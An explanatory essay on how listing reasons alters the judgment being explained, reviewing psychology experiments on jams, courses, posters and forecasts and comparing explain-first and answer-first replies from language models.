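# How Giving Reasons Changes the Judgment Being Explained, in People and Language Models

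## How an explanation can change the judgment it explains

Giving reasons for a judgment can change it. Psychologists have documented this in people who list why they like something before they rate or choose it. A related effect appears in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they write an explanation before their answer. The new judgment may be better or worse than the old one, and the explanation may or may not describe what determined the judgment.

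Suppose a student may take home one of several posters. If an experimenter first asks her to write down why she likes or dislikes each one, she may choose a different poster than she would have otherwise, and she may like it less afterwards. *Self-Knowledge*, a review by Wilson and Dunn (2004), lists lower satisfaction with one's choices among the effects of analysing reasons. A language model can face a similar choice. If a user describes two posters, A and B, and asks which would suit a bedroom, the model might answer "A" when asked for only a letter, but write three sentences about colour and then answer "B" when asked to explain first.

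In psychology, a reasons analysis is an instruction to list reasons before making a judgment. In work on language models, an explain-first reply gives the explanation before the answer, and an answer-first reply gives it after. The baseline in both fields is the direct answer, which a person or model gives when nobody asks for an explanation.

### Inferring causes instead of observing them

The research on people grew out of doubt about whether they know why they judge as they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their evaluations and choices. On this account, someone who has to explain a preference works out what would plausibly cause such a preference and reports that, rather than remembering how it arose. This can feel like introspection, but the explanation is correct only when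 the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Their best-known demonstration took place in a bargain store outside Ann Arbor, Michigan, where they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. Wilson (2002), in *Strangers to Ourselves*, gives the share choosing each pair, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit, the sheerness or the elasticity. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers raised it, all but one shopper denied that it had mattered. (The exception had just learned about order effects in a psychology course, and she had picked the second pair from the left.)

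The result is a little weaker than it looks. Each pair would have drawn about 25 percent of the choices if position had no effect, so position could have produced these figures by swaying only about 21 of every 100 shoppers. Many of those who denied its influence could therefore have been right about themselves, although they were still wrong about the knit.

A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, bears more directly on where such explanations come from. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, among them whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how far each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, the observers, saw no file and only guessed how such facts would influence them.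 For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the five facts, but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98, so the readers could have been accurate without self-knowledge. For ratings of liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than a guess by an observer who knows the general situation. However, each correlation is based on only five facts and on group averages, so it is a coarse test of what any one reader knew.

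Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledged that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. They expected accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes.

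Wilson later narrowed the claim further. In *Strangers to Ourselves* he divides the mind into a conscious self and an "adaptive unconscious", the large part of mental processing that people cannot observe. People have to infer the cause of a response that the unconscious part produces, as the 1977 paper held, but they have privileged access to the cause when conscious thought produces the response, and Wilson writes that the original argument "was wrong about such cases". A customer who thinks that a chicken sandwich would be healthier, and then orders one, can report that thought correctly. Wilson hesitates even about this example, because something she saw earlier in the day may have put the thought in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection (2024) notes some objections and methodological concerns, but reports that psychologists and philosophers now tend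 to accept that people's advantage in knowing the causes of their own judgments is smaller than most laypeople assume.

The shoppers explained their choice after making it, so their mistaken explanations need not have changed it. Wilson and Dunn describe how giving reasons can change a judgment. People asked for reasons give the ones that come easily to mind and fit common ideas about what makes things likeable. They don't notice that these reasons are incomplete or mistaken, so they assume they hold the attitude the reasons imply, and then come to hold it, at least for a time. If colour is easier to talk about than mood, the student may take home the poster whose colours she praised.

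### Text before and after the answer

In a language model the path from explanation to answer is easier to trace. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it predicts each token from the text that precedes it. Reasoning that comes before the answer therefore becomes part of what the answer depends on. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe it as an additional source of information for the response, and as a chance for more computation on the question. (The usual name for step-by-step text of this sort is chain of thought.)

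Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared explanations placed before the answer with explanations placed after it. They point out that an explanation placed after the answer does not influence it under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token and never goes back. A system that instead drafts several complete replies and keeps the best-scoring one could let a later explanation determine which answer it gives.

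The explain-first case has a simple formula. Let x be the question, r an explanation the model might write, and y an answer. Then

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The chance that a model answers y after writing an explanation is a sum over all possible explanations. Each term is the chance that the model writes that explanation, multiplied by the chance that it then answers y. Any single run samples just one explanation and continues from it.

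The probability of a direct answer is a separate quantity, the chance of y when the model writes its answer immediately. For a perfectly coherent reasoner whose explanations only spelled out what it already believed, the two probabilities would be equal, because averaging over all the ways its reasoning might go would give its starting opinion. They need not be equal for a language model. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, breaks more basic rules than this one, since its probability judgments about logically related events systematically fail to add up as probability theory requires.

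Here is an example with invented numbers. Asked directly, a model prefers poster A 70 percent of the time. Asked to explain first, it writes about colour in 60 percent of runs, and after writing about colour it chooses A in only 30 percent of cases. In the other 40 percent of runs it writes about mood, and then it chooses A in 80 percent of cases. The explain-first probability of A is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50

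So the preference for A falls from 70 to 50 percent, although the model has received no new information about either poster. The drop comes entirely from which reasons the model produces and how strongly each one favors A. Telling the model to consider only the mood would have raised the preference to 80 percent.

### When the visible order misleads

An answer-first reply is often not equivalent to a direct answer, though the argument so far has treated it as one. The request for reasons comes before the answer, so a prompt that says "choose one, then explain why" could push a model towards choices that are easy to explain. Worked examples with explanations change the prompt even more. Ye and Durrett gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, a set of sample questions with their answers, followed by a new question to solve. On simple synthetic puzzles about who knows whom, the model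 got 72.0 percent right when the samples contained only answers and 81.1 percent when an explanation followed each sample answer. The model wrote its own explanation after answering, so the improvement came from the explanations in the prompt.

Newer reasoning models also make it harder to compare answer-first and explain-first conditions, because they write working text before they reply. The company running the model may hide that text or show only a summary. A reply that opens with "A" and then gives reasons looks answer-first, but the model may have compared colours and moods at length before replying. An experimenter who can neither turn off the working text nor read it may unknowingly compare two explain-first conditions.

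People can start explaining a choice before they make it. Someone who knows that she will have to justify her choice can rehearse the justification silently, and she may drop an option because it would be awkward to defend. Her choice has then changed because of the audience, while her liking for the posters may be the same as before. Wilson and Dunn propose a different mechanism, in which people talk themselves into a new attitude, and a study that collects reasons face to face can easily mix the two. Letting participants keep their lists private reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

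### What an experiment has to measure

It helps to keep three questions apart: whether the judgment moved, whether it got worse, and whether the explanation is faithful.

Comparing a judgment with the direct answer shows whether the judgment changed. Deciding whether it got worse also requires an outside standard, such as expert ratings, later satisfaction or a known correct answer. The invented model above went from 70 to 50 percent for poster A, but we can't say its judgment got worse without some standard for bedroom posters.

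An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer, and a rationalisation if it supports the answer without doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they then used sleight of hand to present the rejected face as the chosen one. Participants noticed the switch only 28 percent of the time. Some who missed it defended "their" choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. One man who had chosen a dark-haired woman was shown a blonde instead, and explained the choice by saying he loved blondes. His explanation cannot be faithful, because he never made the choice he was explaining.

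How fluent and sensible an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is accurate. Ye and Durrett scored explanations on whether they were factual, meaning true to the text the model had read, and consistent, meaning that a human reader would see the answer as following from them. When InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, answered the synthetic puzzles first and explained afterwards, 95.2 percent of its explanations were consistent with its answers but only 51.6 percent were factual. A model that has already written a wrong answer can still give a fully consistent explanation by making up a fact that supports it. Even an explanation that passes both tests may have had no part in producing the answer. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

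An explanation can also be partly faithful. In the invented example, the sentences about colour help produce the answer B, so an explanation that cites colour is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out why colour came up and mood did not.

People readily say what influenced them, which makes it easy to underrate the need for a direct-answer control. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 percent of those students said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But a control group that watched in quiet rated it no higher. The researchers had also expected the noise to lower the ratings, and Wilson later wrote that they were "completely wrong". Similarly, if a person or a model says "thinking about the colours changed my mind", we still need to find out what the answer would have been without the thinking.

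A control is not much use without a measure of ordinary variation, meaning how much answers differ when the same question is repeated. Ku and colleagues report that both people and GPT-4 give different probability judgments when asked about the same event repeatedly, and that these judgments vary most for middling probabilities. In the poster example, two direct answers from the same model would disagree in 42 percent of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while a direct answer and an explain-first answer would disagree in 50 percent. An experimenter who ran each condition once and attributed all the changed answers to the explanations would mostly be counting ordinary variation.

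Greedy decoding removes most of this randomness, but the model's answers still depend on the details of the prompt. Ye and Durrett therefore repeated their tests with several random sets of worked examples. On one difficult question-answering dataset, GPT-3 averaged 49.1 percent without explanations and 54.1 percent with explanations before the answers. Without explanations, the standard deviation across example sets was 6.2 points, larger than the apparent gain.

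Averages can also hide changes that did occur. If the invented model wrote about colour in only 20 percent of runs and about mood in 80 percent, its explain-first probability of A would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. This equals the direct figure, so a comparison of averages would find no effect, even though the model would choose B in 70 percent of the runs where it wrote about colour. The same can happen in a group of people if listing reasons makes some of them like a thing more and others like it less. With a model, researchers can address this by running the same question many times in each condition and examining each question separately. People cannot choose afresh once they have explained themselves, so psychologists compare randomly assigned groups and often check whether the ratings still predict anything, as well as comparing their averages. Several of the studies that Wilson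 and Dunn review found that analysing reasons weakened the correlation between the feelings people expressed and what they later did, which can happen without any change in the average rating.

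## Strawberry jams, college courses and basketball forecasts

The best-known test of whether listing reasons makes a judgment worse used strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five brands. Students who had first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with trained tasters than students who had not. The paper also includes a study of 243 students choosing college courses, which separates two ways introspection might change a choice.

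### Five jams

Wilson and Schooler chose five jams from a ranking of 45 brands in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. They bought the brands ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, so the jams differed widely in quality. Seven trained tasters had scored every brand on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, according to *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's guide to rerunning the experiment.

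Each student came to the laboratory alone and tasted a teaspoon of each jam. About half had written instructions to analyse why they felt the way they did about each jam, and after tasting they listed their reasons for liking or disliking it. The others listed their reasons for choosing their university major. This control task was well chosen because both groups wrote down reasons between tasting and rating, and only the subject differed. Everyone then rated each jam from 1 to 9.

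The experimenters also tried to keep the students from worrying about an audience. They said that the list of reasons was only for organising one's thoughts, and had the students throw it in the bin. A second experimenter, who did not know which list a student had written, handed out the rating form, and the student posted it through a slot in a covered box. (The researchers must have taken the lists back out of the bin, because they later compared them with the ratings.)

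To measure agreement with the experts, the researchers calculated a rank correlation for each student. With five jams and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²) / 20

where each d is the difference between a jam's place in the student's order and its place in the experts' order. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders average 0. The control group averaged 0.55 and the group that listed reasons averaged 0.11, according to the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. For comparison, a student who agreed with the experts except for swapping the first jam with the third and the fourth with the fifth would score 0.5. Swapping the best jam with the fourth would be enough to bring the score down to 0.1.

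The difference of 0.44 is large for such a small study. If students ordered five jams at random, their correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average for a group of about 25 would have a standard error of about 0.1. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the observed difference is roughly three standard errors. However, every student tasted the same five jams. Testing more students would have made the averages more precise, but it would not have shown whether the result holds for other jams or other foods.

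### How reasons could change the weights

Wilson and Schooler explain the result as a change in which attributes people rely on. A taster's first reaction to a jam reflects many of its qualities, including some that are hard to name. Wilson and Dunn describe the reasons that come to mind as easy and plausible ones. A taster might cite chunkiness, even if it hardly affected the first reaction. Writing about chunkiness makes it seem more important, and the taster's rating shifts to match.

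A simple model treats liking as a weighted sum of attributes. Suppose that one jam scores 8 for flavour and 3 for texture, and another scores 5 for flavour and 8 for texture. A taster who gives flavour a weight of 0.8 and texture 0.2 likes the first jam better, by 7.0 to 5.6. If writing about texture changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the second jam wins by 6.8 to 5.0. Neither jam tastes any different from before, and the taster may have described both of them accurately. (These numbers are invented.)

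*Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) also supports this account by citing a strong correlation between the attitudes implied by the students' written reasons and their ratings. The correlation isn't much evidence by itself, because a student who already disliked a jam would write unfavourable things about it and rate it low even if the writing changed nothing. But if the lists had only recorded what the students already felt, their ratings should have agreed with the experts' about as well as the control group's did. Together, the two findings make it more likely that the students adopted the attitudes their reasons implied.

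Newell and Shanks suggest that the students may have made their ratings match their reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. The bin and the covered box make this less likely, though people may also want to seem consistent to themselves. A wish for consistency would explain why the ratings followed the reasons, but not why the reasons implied a different order from the experts'.

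Each student rated only five jams, too few to estimate how much weight that student gave each attribute. Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, collected many more ratings from each person. In one study participants rated 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, such as a straight or crooked nose. In another they rated 60 yearbook photographs that varied along six dimensions. Half of the participants in each study analysed their reasons, which made their weights more variable and less consistent.

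In the invented example, the taster switches to a new set of weights and applies it to both jams. Levine and colleagues' results suggest that the weights may instead keep shifting, so that a crooked nose counts heavily against one face and barely at all against the next. Someone who judges like that will agree less with almost any standard, because their ratings have become noisier. Either a single switch or constant shifting could have produced the fall from 0.55 to 0.11.

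It also seems to matter that the experimenters asked people for reasons rather than just asking them to think aloud. Schooler and colleagues discuss a large review in which Ericsson and Simon concluded that thinking aloud during a task usually has little or no effect on performance. The exceptions came when an experimenter asked for more than people would have reported spontaneously, such as reasons for their thoughts. Wilson and Schooler did ask for reasons, so their study gives no grounds to expect that merely muttering "too sweet" while eating would have changed a taster's judgment of the jams.

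### Nine psychology courses

In the second study, students read detailed information about nine psychology courses. One group only read it, and another wrote down why they might or might not want to take each course. A third, the "rate all" group, stopped at every piece of information and rated whether it made them more or less likely to take the course. Students who had already taken the courses served as the experts, according to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper. The researchers collected course ratings and checked which courses the students registered for.

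People who list reasons pick out a few attributes, and may pick the wrong ones, whereas people who rate every attribute have to consider each in turn, which makes trivial facts seem nearly as important as major ones. Wilson and Schooler argue that this moderates people's judgments, so the options seem more alike.

Here is an invented example of the flattening. Two courses have the following scores for teaching and for three minor attributes:

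| | Teaching | Time of day | Room | Type of exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Course B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

A student who gives teaching a weight of 0.7 and each minor attribute 0.1 scores course A at 7.5 and course B at 3.9. If the student considers all the information and weights every attribute equally, both courses score 5.25, and the student no longer prefers the well-taught course to the badly taught one.

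The strengths and weaknesses of real options may not cancel out so exactly, but they tend to offset each other when attributes vary independently and by similar amounts. An equal-weight average of four such attributes has only half the spread of any one of them. Equal weights do the most damage when one attribute deserves most of the weight, and none when the attributes are equally important or the good options are good in every respect.

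The two kinds of introspection also had somewhat different effects. AcaWiki reports that the rate-all group favoured the highly rated courses less than the control group did, while the ratings of the students who listed reasons did not differ significantly from the control group's. Both groups were less likely than the control group to register for the highly rated courses, and the effect was larger in the rate-all group. Wilson and Schooler's conclusion that both kinds of introspection led to choices further from expert opinion is therefore correct, but the evidence for listing reasons comes only from registrations. This makes the course study better evidence against rating every attribute than against giving reasons.

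In *Thinking too much or too little*, Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) reran the course experiment with some changes. Students who reflected on their decision processes generally distinguished less between important and unimportant information than the control group did, much as the flattening account predicts. But they also processed the information less, so the problem may be too little thinking rather than too much, as the original paper's title suggests. Reflecting on how they were deciding may have left them less attention for the courses themselves. The students also said that they had not weighted the information as they should have, which makes it harder to argue that they had deliberately switched to a strategy that suited them better.

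### Whether a preference for jam can be mistaken

A student who prefers the 32nd-ranked jam to the top-ranked one hasn't obviously made a mistake. The magazine's tasters were scoring sensory characteristics, and students can enjoy jams that score badly. On this objection, the correlation of 0.11 shows only that the students who listed reasons had different preferences from the experts.

The control group partly answers this question. These students had no training but still ranked the jams in roughly the experts' order, so the ranking seems to reflect what ordinary students like in a jam. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so those who listed reasons would probably have agreed with the experts about as well if they had written about their majors instead. Listing reasons moved them away from preferences they would otherwise have shared with other students.

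But to conclude that their new preferences were worse, we also have to assume that the original ones were good. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explicitly assume this, writing that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. They also concede that a change of attitude is not harmful in itself, and that one could even see the new attitudes as better informed. Similarly, according to AcaWiki's summary of the 1991 paper, introspection could help people whose starting preferences are poor.

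The experts are also an awkward standard for an argument against analysis, since they had judged each jam on 16 separate characteristics, evidently without ruining their judgment. Newell and Shanks point out that experts have a vocabulary for fine distinctions of taste, which most students lack. Perhaps analysis harms students' judgments because they have too few words for what they taste, in which case training might prevent the harm.

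The course study has a slightly better standard, because its experts were students who had already taken the courses the others were choosing from. But a course that suited most of them could still bore someone with different interests. A personal choice should be judged by whether the chooser is happy with it later, which Wilson and his colleagues measured in their poster experiment. Predictions avoid this difficulty because they can be checked against what happens.

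### Couples, acquaintances and basketball games

Wilson, Dunn and three colleagues had already used real outcomes in a 1984 paper, *Effects of Analyzing Reasons on Attitude–Behavior Consistency*. In one study, people in dating relationships rated how well things were going, and the researchers checked months later which couples were still together. The ratings predicted this less well when people had listed reasons first.

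A happy rating can be accurate even if the couple later breaks up, since people change and one partner may move away. But such events should have affected both groups about equally, so they can't easily explain why one group's ratings were less predictive. More likely, some people thought of unusually good reasons for being in their relationship and others thought of unusually poor ones, and both adjusted their ratings to match while their underlying feelings stayed much the same.

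In three studies reported in *Knowing What You'll Do* (Wilson and LaFleur, 1995), college students predicted whether they would act in various friendly or unfriendly ways towards an acquaintance. Some first analysed why they would or would not do so. These students were more likely to say that they would perform the behaviour, whether it was friendly or unfriendly, but no more likely to actually do it, so their predictions were less accurate than those of the control group.

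This is stronger evidence of harm than the jam study offers. Each prediction could be checked against the student's own behaviour, so no expert had to decide what the student ought to want. Writing down reasons also did not change the behaviour itself. If listing reasons for inviting an acquaintance to lunch had made the invitation more likely, the prediction could have come true because of the exercise.

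Wilson and LaFleur describe the direction of the errors as a confirmation bias. The instructions mentioned reasons for and against, but thinking about an action seems to have made it easier to imagine doing it. The effect was especially strong when the behaviour did not match a student's initial liking for the acquaintance, such as when she considered doing something friendly for a person she disliked. Her feelings would normally have kept her from doing it, and a list of plausible reasons made those feelings easier to overlook.

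Analysing their reasons lowered the students' accuracy but not their confidence, so they became more overconfident. They seem not to have noticed that their predictions were getting worse.

Halberstadt and Levine (1999) tested how giving reasons affects basketball forecasts, in an experiment that Tom Adams describes in *Significance*, a statistics magazine. In 1995 and 1996, people who considered themselves basketball experts predicted the eight games in one round of the American college tournament. One group analysed each game and listed three reasons for each prediction. The other group was told to go with gut feeling and avoid drawn-out analysis. The group that gave reasons got 65.2 percent of the games right, compared with 70.4 percent for the gut-feeling group, a statistically significant difference. The betting favourites won 78.1 percent of the time.

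In a round of eight games, this is a small difference, about 5.2 correct predictions against 5.6. There was no comparison group without special instructions, so the gap could mean that giving reasons hurt, that the instruction to trust one's gut helped, or some of each. There were also only sixteen games over the two years. Two or three upsets that people are less likely to predict after analyzing the games could account for much of the gap, however many people took part.

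Halberstadt and Levine offered two explanations. Looking for reasons may bring specific knowledge to mind, such as a star player's recent form, and lead fans to neglect the base rate, which is how often the stronger team wins. Alternatively, deliberate thought may disrupt an automatic skill that experienced fans have. The betting figures fit the base-rate explanation better. Picking the market's favourites would have beaten both groups, so even the fans who relied on gut feeling were not especially skilled, though they predicted better than those who gave reasons.

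The basketball result also seems to conflict with another of Wilson and Schooler's findings. According to AcaWiki, introspection did not change the decisions of people who knew more about their own attitudes. The basketball fans considered themselves experts, yet they still made worse forecasts when they gave reasons. Knowing a lot about a subject may be different from knowing one's own attitude to it, and a knowledgeable fan has more material for a persuasive but bad argument.

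### Newell and Shanks's criticism

The jam study is now a standard example for the claim that too much thinking is bad and that people should therefore trust their unconscious. In their critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks question how much the unconscious explains people's decisions. They apply this criticism to the jam study in an MIT Press Reader article from their book *Open Minded*. They note that Wilson and Schooler themselves concluded more cautiously that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

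One of their objections concerns memory. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they had to recall five similar flavours and may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons immediately after each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but such a small group is only weak evidence. The control group also had to wait before rating, so delay alone cannot explain the result, but they did not have to recall the jams while they waited.

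Newell and Shanks themselves describe an experiment that makes memory a less likely explanation for the wider effect. Nalini Ambady had people rate how effective teachers were from very short video clips, and compared their ratings with those of students who had taken a whole course with the same teacher. Some participants rated each clip straight away. Others counted backwards in nines from 1,000 while watching, spent a minute listing reasons before rating, or waited for a minute before rating. The participants who listed reasons were much less accurate than the other three groups, which all did about equally well. They listed their reasons after every clip, so they did not have to keep several teachers apart in memory.

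Newell and Shanks accept that introspection can sometimes make judgments worse, but they reject the inference that the better judgments made without it came from an unconscious process. They distinguish the immediate basis of a choice from its more distant causes. Someone who orders a garlic dish because she believes it is healthy is aware of that belief, even if she has forgotten that her mother taught it to her. Similarly, a student may rate a jam by how good it tastes when asked directly and by its texture after listing reasons, and be aware of the basis each time. The jam study shows that the basis changed, but it can't show that the student was unaware of the original one.

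This seems right, and most of Wilson and Schooler's account is compatible with it. The weights a person gives to attributes can change whether or not the person was aware of the old ones. People who list reasons will give too little weight to an attribute if it is hard to describe or easy to leave out.

They also argue that very few studies show reasons making choices objectively worse, as opposed to less like other people's. This fairly describes the jam and course studies. It applies less well to Wilson and LaFleur's students and the basketball fans, whose predictions turned out to be false. The best evidence of harm therefore comes from predictions rather than choices, which makes it a questionable basis for advice about how to choose.

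Much of their article concerns a different claim, that people decide better if they stop deliberating and rely on unconscious thought. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues tested this with imaginary cars. Participants saw ten facts about each of four cars, one at a time and in random order. Some then solved anagrams, and 60 percent of them chose the best car. Among those who spent the time deliberating, 25 percent did, the rate expected from random guessing. Many later researchers, including Newell and Shanks, could not reproduce the effect. In a study of almost 400 people, about 60 percent on average chose the best option, regardless of how they had to decide.

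These failures weaken the case for sleeping on a decision, but they provide little evidence about the effects of giving reasons. The people who deliberated over the cars thought silently and from memory, and nobody asked them to justify anything. It is quite possible that silent thought is harmless or useful, and that having to justify a judgment in writing distorts it.

### The replication record

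Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the jam study, a new experiment that closely follows the original procedure. The study appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts has a page covering 145 findings from that journal. The page lists no attempt to repeat the jam and course studies, the self-prediction studies or the 1984 research that included the couples. A missing entry means only that the atlas's editors have not indexed an attempt, not that the finding failed to replicate. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's guide gives a laboratory most of what it would need to repeat the jam study, but the results they discuss are from the original experiment.

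For now, the support comes from experiments that changed the materials or the method. Ambady's teacher ratings are the most reassuring because they had an outside standard and a control for delay. Tordesillas and Chaiken came closest to repeating one of the original studies, but they focused on how students used the information and reached a somewhat different explanation. These experiments suggest that the effect is not limited to five brands of jam. They don't establish whether the true difference for those jams is close to 0.44, and small early studies with striking results tend to overestimate effects.

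Langbehn's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Tennessee, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, challenges the basketball finding more directly. If each person predicts eight games and the predictions are independent, an experiment needs roughly 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the original gap of five percentage points. A null result therefore doesn't rule out that giving reasons makes forecasts slightly less accurate, but the evidence that it does is weak, because the original gap was small and there was no neutral control group.

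## Posters chosen after listing reasons

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people were happy with what they chose, which a magazine's ranking of jams cannot show. Women chose a poster to take home and reported how satisfied they were with it about three weeks later. Those who had first listed reasons for liking or disliking each poster were more likely to choose an unpopular one, and they were later less satisfied with their choice.

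### An unobserved choice

Forty-three female undergraduates at the University of Virginia took part one at a time, each sitting about three metres from five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which had done well in a pretest. The other three, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats, were humorous and had done much worse.

About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the control group wrote about their major, their choice of university and their career plans. The lists of reasons went in a bin, as in the jam study. Everyone then rated the posters privately from 1 to 9.

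The experimenter then said that the study was over and offered each student a surprise gift, a copy of whichever poster she liked best. The experimenter left the room while the student picked one from bins of rolled-up posters that showed only their blank backs. The researchers later identified each choice by counting the posters left in each bin. Students therefore had little reason to take the Monet to look cultured, or a cat poster to match what they had written.

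| Poster | Average liking, control | Average liking, reasons | Taken by, control (of 21) | Taken by, reasons (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Monet | 7.5 | 6.6 | 13 | 9 |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.9 | 6.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.0 | 5.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1 | 2 |

(The first eight women saw slightly different humorous posters, and the ratings of the humorous posters leave them out.)

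In the control group, 20 of 21 women took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 in the group that listed reasons. The other nine women, eight of whom had listed reasons, took a humorous poster. If the instruction to list reasons had made no difference, the probability that one or none of those nine would be in the control group was only about 1.3 percent.

On average, the women who listed reasons still rated the art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, a little higher than the humorous ones (6.0 against 5.5), but the difference was much larger in the control group (7.1 against 3.9). If they had chosen as the control group did, about 21 of them would have taken an art poster, so the instruction to list reasons probably changed the type of poster that about seven women took.

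### The follow-up call

At the end of the semester, a caller who did not know each woman's group reached 40 of the 43. The first eight women were called about six months after the experiment, and the others an average of 25 days after it. Excluding the first eight did not change the result.

The caller asked each woman whether she still had the poster and, if so, had her read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom of it. The caller also asked whether she had hung it up, whether she planned to keep it over the summer, how much she now liked it, and how much money she would want for it. The researchers converted the answers to standard scores, on which 0 is the average for all the women and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The control group averaged 0.26 and the group that listed reasons averaged −0.26, a statistically significant difference.

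Each woman judged her own poster after living with it, but her judgment is only indirect evidence of whether she chose well. A woman who took home a cat poster never learned how she would have felt about the Monet, so only the comparison between groups can show that she would probably have been happier with a different poster.

One simpler explanation that Wilson and colleagues checked is that listing reasons made the women like posters less in general, and that this effect lasted. Their ratings on the day were no lower overall than the control group's, and they rated the poster they went on to take at 8.4, compared with 7.9 in the control group. Adjusting for these ratings did not remove the later difference in satisfaction.

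The other explanation is that listing reasons flattened the women's preferences, leaving them without a real favourite. Each woman's highest and lowest ratings should then have been closer together, but they were not significantly so, though a test with 43 women could have missed a mild flattening. Opinions of the Monet varied considerably more among the women who listed reasons (standard deviation 2.8) than in the control group (1.7). The average ratings for the two kinds of poster seem to have converged mainly because the women disagreed more with one another.

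### From the reasons to the ratings

An assistant divided what the women had written into separate reasons, just under three per poster. About a fifth of the reasons concerned colours, and 22 percent concerned feelings or memories. Only 3 percent mentioned the artist or photographer, although two of the posters were by Monet and Van Gogh.

The women listed an average of 1.95 reasons for liking the humorous posters and 0.92 for disliking them. For the art posters, they listed 1.59 and 1.20, a difference that was not significant. Since the control group clearly preferred the art posters, these lists probably don't accurately reflect the women's first reactions. The women seem to have found it easier to think of reasons for liking the humorous posters.

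The assistant then scored how much each woman's reasons implied she liked each poster. Across a woman's five posters, these scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with her ratings. Their correlation with her choice was 0.58.

As with the jams, this correlation could arise without the reasons having any influence, if the women wrote down what they already felt. The correlation is so high that the lists and the ratings contain almost the same information, but it doesn't show which influenced the other.

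Random assignment deals with part of this problem, because existing tastes can't easily explain why the groups chose differently. But it shows only that the instruction made a difference, not how. Women writing about the posters probably looked at them for longer than women writing about their majors. If looking longer made the cartoons more appealing, the women would have written down their new opinions and rated the posters to match, and the correlation would be just as high.

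To show that the content of the reasons matters, an experimenter has to vary it. *Effects of Introspecting About Reasons* (Wilson, Hodges and LaFleur, 1995) came close to doing so. College students formed an impression of a woman, and the researchers then made either good or bad thoughts about her easier to remember. After a delay, half of the students analysed the reasons for their attitude and the other half only recalled what she had done. The attitudes of those who analysed reasons depended more on what they could recall about her. Both groups had been thinking about her, so extra attention does not easily explain the difference.

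*Talking about art can alter our appreciation of it* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ayumi Yamada showed 129 students one representational and one abstract painting by Piet Mondrian. Some had to say why they liked both paintings, some had to say why they disliked both, and a control group said nothing. Giving reasons for liking the paintings made students more likely to choose the representational one as their favourite, while giving reasons for disliking them made students more likely to choose the abstract one. If longer looking had caused the effect, it should have favoured the same painting in both cases. Yamada attributes the results to realistic pictures being easier to talk about, which makes them easier to both praise and criticise.

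The particular reasons may not be the whole cause, however. McGlone, Kobrynowicz and Alexander (*A certain Je Ne Sais Quoi*, 2005) found that when people who knew little about art gave reasons for liking or disliking one abstract work, their judgment of a second work also changed, though they had given no reasons for that one. Trying to describe what they perceived had a similar effect. This suggests that putting a picture into words leads people to appraise it part by part, and that they continue to do so with the next picture.

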